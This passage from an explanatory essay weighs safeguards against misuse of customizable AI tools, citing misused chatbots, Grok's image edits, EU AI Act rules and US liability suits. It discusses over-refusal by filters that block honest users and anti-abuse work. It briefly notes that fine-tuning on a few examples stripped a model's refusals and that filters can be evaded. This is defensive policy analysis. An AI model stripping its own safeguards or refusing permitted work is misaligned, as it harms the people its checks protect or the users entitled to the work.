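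So the company should use such a filter to choose which chatbots people review. At three minutes per chatbot, one reviewer could check the flagged ones in about five months, compared with 18 years for the whole collection. Suppose the reviewer correctly removes 90% of the misused chatbots and mistakenly removes 1% of the harmless ones. The company then takes down 1,754 misused chatbots and 151 harmless ones, so 92% of its removals are correct. The main risk is boredom, because a reviewer who sees eight harmless chatbots for each misused one may start to approve everything.

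Cutting the filter's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.26% would make half of its flags correct. Catching every misused chatbot without reducing false alarms would barely raise the share of correct flags, to 12%. The two readers confirmed 65% of the 3,166 chatbots that Shen and colleagues' own tool flagged, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%. But nobody knows how many misused chatbots the tool missed, and filters that flag fewer chatbots usually miss more of the misused ones.

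A second filter could also help if the company acted only when both filters agreed. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two filters would catch 1,851 misused chatbots and wrongly flag about 300 harmless ones. In practice, their mistakes would overlap. Both could wrongly flag a tool for detecting fake news, and both would miss a harmful chatbot with an innocent listing if they checked only the listing.

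Filters also struggle when the harm comes from an item's context. Hitler's remark about his father's career, for example, is harmless on its own but not when a soft-drink company posts it. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can evade three widely used commercial image filters, and recommends using such filters only as one layer among several.

### Logs, rate limits and an off switch

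Some misuse will get past all of this, so a deployer needs to notice and stop it. The user codes that OpenAI recommends attaching to requests also let the deployer trace abuse to one account. The deployer makes each code by scrambling a username or email address, so OpenAI doesn't learn who the user is. Visitors who haven't logged in get a code for their session, which they can presumably replace by starting a new session. OpenAI also advises giving users an easy way to report problems and having a person read the reports. People who don't use the product should be able to report problems too, because some of those affected, like the Crecentes, are not customers.

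Logs cost users some privacy, which Epic protected by keeping no transcripts of conversations with Darth Vader.

Rate limits work best against people who need many attempts. Under the old limit on GPTs of 40 messages every three hours, one account would have needed a month to get 10,000 answers to a single request, as Angell and colleagues did in their tests. But many people making a few attempts each can reach the same total. Klein's spammer sent about 5,000 messages from 259 addresses, or about 19 from each, so a limit per address might not have stopped him, but a limit on the form's total messages would have. Most builders of misused GPTs made only one, so a limit on the number of GPTs per builder would not have affected them. Rate limits also hamper people who look for misuse, and kept Shen and colleagues from messaging every chatbot in their collection.

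A company that builds an off switch for a feature should decide in advance what would justify using it and who may do so at any hour, because the feature will probably be at its most popular when someone needs to shut it off. Musk was celebrating Grok's growth in the same week governments were demanding answers about the pictures. The switch should also disable only what is being misused. X could have turned off edits of other people's photographs and left the rest of Grok running, so honest users would have lost little. A switch that trips automatically after a certain number of complaints is riskier, since hostile users could trigger it by complaining.

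### Foreseeable misuse in the EU's AI Act

The July 2026 amendment did not change the AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as the current text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The definition covers uses that a company did not intend but could expect from people, and it sets no minimum likelihood. A company apparently has to foresee that people will misuse its product, and roughly how, but not when or how often.

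The definition creates no duty by itself, but Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to assess and manage the risks of such misuse. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The card company is a provider under the Act, but its birthday-card generator would not count as high-risk.

These duties also do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary of the July amendment, lists the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as toys and medical devices.

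The ban on AI-made intimate images is already in force and covers every kind of AI system, including those already on sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced it, prohibits tools intended for making such images. It also prohibits a general image tool if all of the following are true:

1. The tool's design or functions make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
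2. Users can get them without significant technical modification.
3. The tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The regulation's introduction lists measures that could count as safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filters, limits on use, abuse detection and a way to report images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them unlikely enough. A company whose only safeguard was a prohibition in its terms of service would almost certainly fail this test.

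In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* that a provider with appropriate safeguards should not be liable for other people's misuse or for jailbreaks. The final text grants only part of this protection. Adequate safeguards protect a provider, but they must account for foreseeable ways around them, and a jailbreak that relies on clever wording involves no technical modification.

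It is harder to say whether fine-tuning is a "significant" modification. The ten examples that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals made only a very small technical change. The answer would matter to the maker of a downloaded image model if someone could make it produce nudes as easily. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban may help. They are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

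Most of Grok's bikini pictures would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because the regulation's introduction excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if their intimate parts are not visible. The pictures may still break other laws.

The ban also treats users differently from providers. A business that uses an image tool breaks the ban only if it intends to make forbidden images. The Act's duties for users don't cover purely private use, so making a fake nude from a neighbour's photograph at home is a matter for criminal law.

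Kitson reports that national authorities are the main enforcers. But Cooley explains that the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, is solely responsible for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Grok appears to fit that description.

### When fine-tuning brings a developer's duties

The Act also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. These duties rarely apply to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at fine-tuning that uses one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even a company above that threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data.

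According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the threshold is a proxy for a broader test of whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from the most capable models).

The computing power used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to whether it still refuses harmful requests. Training a given model takes computing power roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so if the developer used 2 trillion tokens, a customer would cross the European Commission's threshold for taking on a developer's duties only after fine-tuning on about 670 billion. Ten harmful examples come to a few thousand tokens. The Commission set the threshold high to spare ordinary customers paperwork, which is sensible for cases like the grandfather's letters. But it also means that someone who deliberately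 strips out a model's safety training will practically never acquire those duties by doing so. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission promises to consider each case individually.

A company that fine-tunes a model and offers the result in a product under its own name is the provider of that system and is subject to the ban on intimate images.

Once the European Union's high-risk rules take effect, a business that turns an ordinary chatbot into one that ranks job applicants will become the provider of a high-risk system. The July amendment obliges the chatbot's original provider to help the business with documents and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service that clearly rules this out may do little to prevent misuse, but it releases the original provider from the duty to help.

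### Foreseeable misuse in American courts

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so the question mostly arises when someone sues over harm. Under product liability law, if a manufacturer could have foreseen a misuse and a reasonable design change would have prevented the injury, it usually can't avoid liability by showing that the customer misused the product. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair should hold someone standing on it. The details vary by state.

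According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, people suing AI companies argue that a design is defective either because the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or because the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The second argument suits cases of misuse better because it lets a court ask what a safeguard would have cost. For example, a court could compare Grok's editor with a version that can't alter strangers' photographs.

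Judges have not settled whether software like this is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that courts have begun to avoid the question by looking at one feature at a time. They ask whether each works like a component or safety mechanism of an ordinary product, then consider warnings, default settings, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. According to the National Law Review, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to throw out all of the claims in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, which included strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). The case settled in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims.

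Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI applies the same approach to misuse by strangers. The Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review explains that victims of fake sexual images have usually been able to sue only the people who made them, because a federal law, Section 230, protects online platforms from liability for what users post. St. Clair argues instead that Grok itself is a defective product. A class action filed in California the same month accuses xAI of failing to build in safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

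xAI's terms of service have become part of the fight. According to the public broadcaster KQED, people suing over Grok's images objected that the company had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens they supposedly agreed to. One of them had joined in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions. A deployer that wants to rely on its rules should at least be able to prove that users saw them.

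Companies also dispute what they could have foreseen. A woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responded that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But a National Law Review article about lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect on users' mental health warns AI companies that they can no longer win by arguing "We couldn't have known."

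Both positions may be right, because a company can know that some users will become dangerous without knowing which ones. A defective design claim needs only that general knowledge, whereas a duty to warn the victims of a particular crime would normally require more specific knowledge. Each published case of customization tools being misused makes general knowledge easier to prove. xAI would have difficulty explaining the consumer groups' letter of August 2025 to a jury.

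### The case against tight limits

Opponents of strict safeguards point out that most of the people these safeguards affect are honest. The filter in the example flagged 15,065 harmless chatbots to catch 1,948 misused ones. In real cases, safeguards have even blocked people working against abuse. Ayala's organization couldn't train its classifier because Microsoft's check rejected the violent examples it needed. Coca-Cola's South African website wouldn't print the word "gay". Many people who get an unexplained refusal presumably give up without complaining, so the company may never learn how many it turned away.

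If the company removes everything the filter flags, it blocks 7.7 harmless chatbots for each misused one, so removal does more good than harm only if a misused chatbot does more than 7.7 times as much damage as a wrongful block. A sports-betting adviser probably doesn't do that much damage, but a chatbot that imitates a murdered girl does far more. The wrongful blocks are therefore a good reason to use different cut-offs for different harms and to let people appeal, but a weak argument against filtering the worst material.

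Limits can also suppress things that embarrass a company but harm nobody. Nike refused to print "sweatshop" on a pair of shoes, and with stricter limits Chevrolet would have deleted every caption about global warming. A company has the right to choose what goes on its products, but if it cites its safety rules as the reason, users will trust those rules less when they matter.

The law may push companies to be too cautious, because a victim of misuse can sue, while someone whose harmless chatbot was removed usually has no case worth bringing. European lawmakers tried to allow for this by requiring only "reasonable" safeguards and leaving partly nude pictures, clothing try-on apps and medical images outside the ban. AlgorithmWatch was particularly worried about open-source developers, who can't filter or switch off a model once people have downloaded it. The European Union responded by letting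 regulators consider how a system was released when judging which corrections are reasonable.

The other main objection is that people who can't misuse one tool will use another. This is largely true of fine-tuning, since anyone can download a text model that doesn't refuse requests. Strict checks on a paid service may even make matters worse by moving misuse from a company that keeps records to private computers, where nobody keeps them.

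Users blocked from making sexualized images with Grok were much less able to get the same thing elsewhere than users of other tools. Grok made far more of these images than the leading sites devoted to them. Those sites already existed, but few of Grok's users seem to have been using them. X offered a free tool under every photograph and an audience for the result, which users could not get by switching to an app. Nobody has measured how many moved to other sites after X's restrictions, but those who did had more work to do, and the woman in the picture no longer found it among the replies to her own post.
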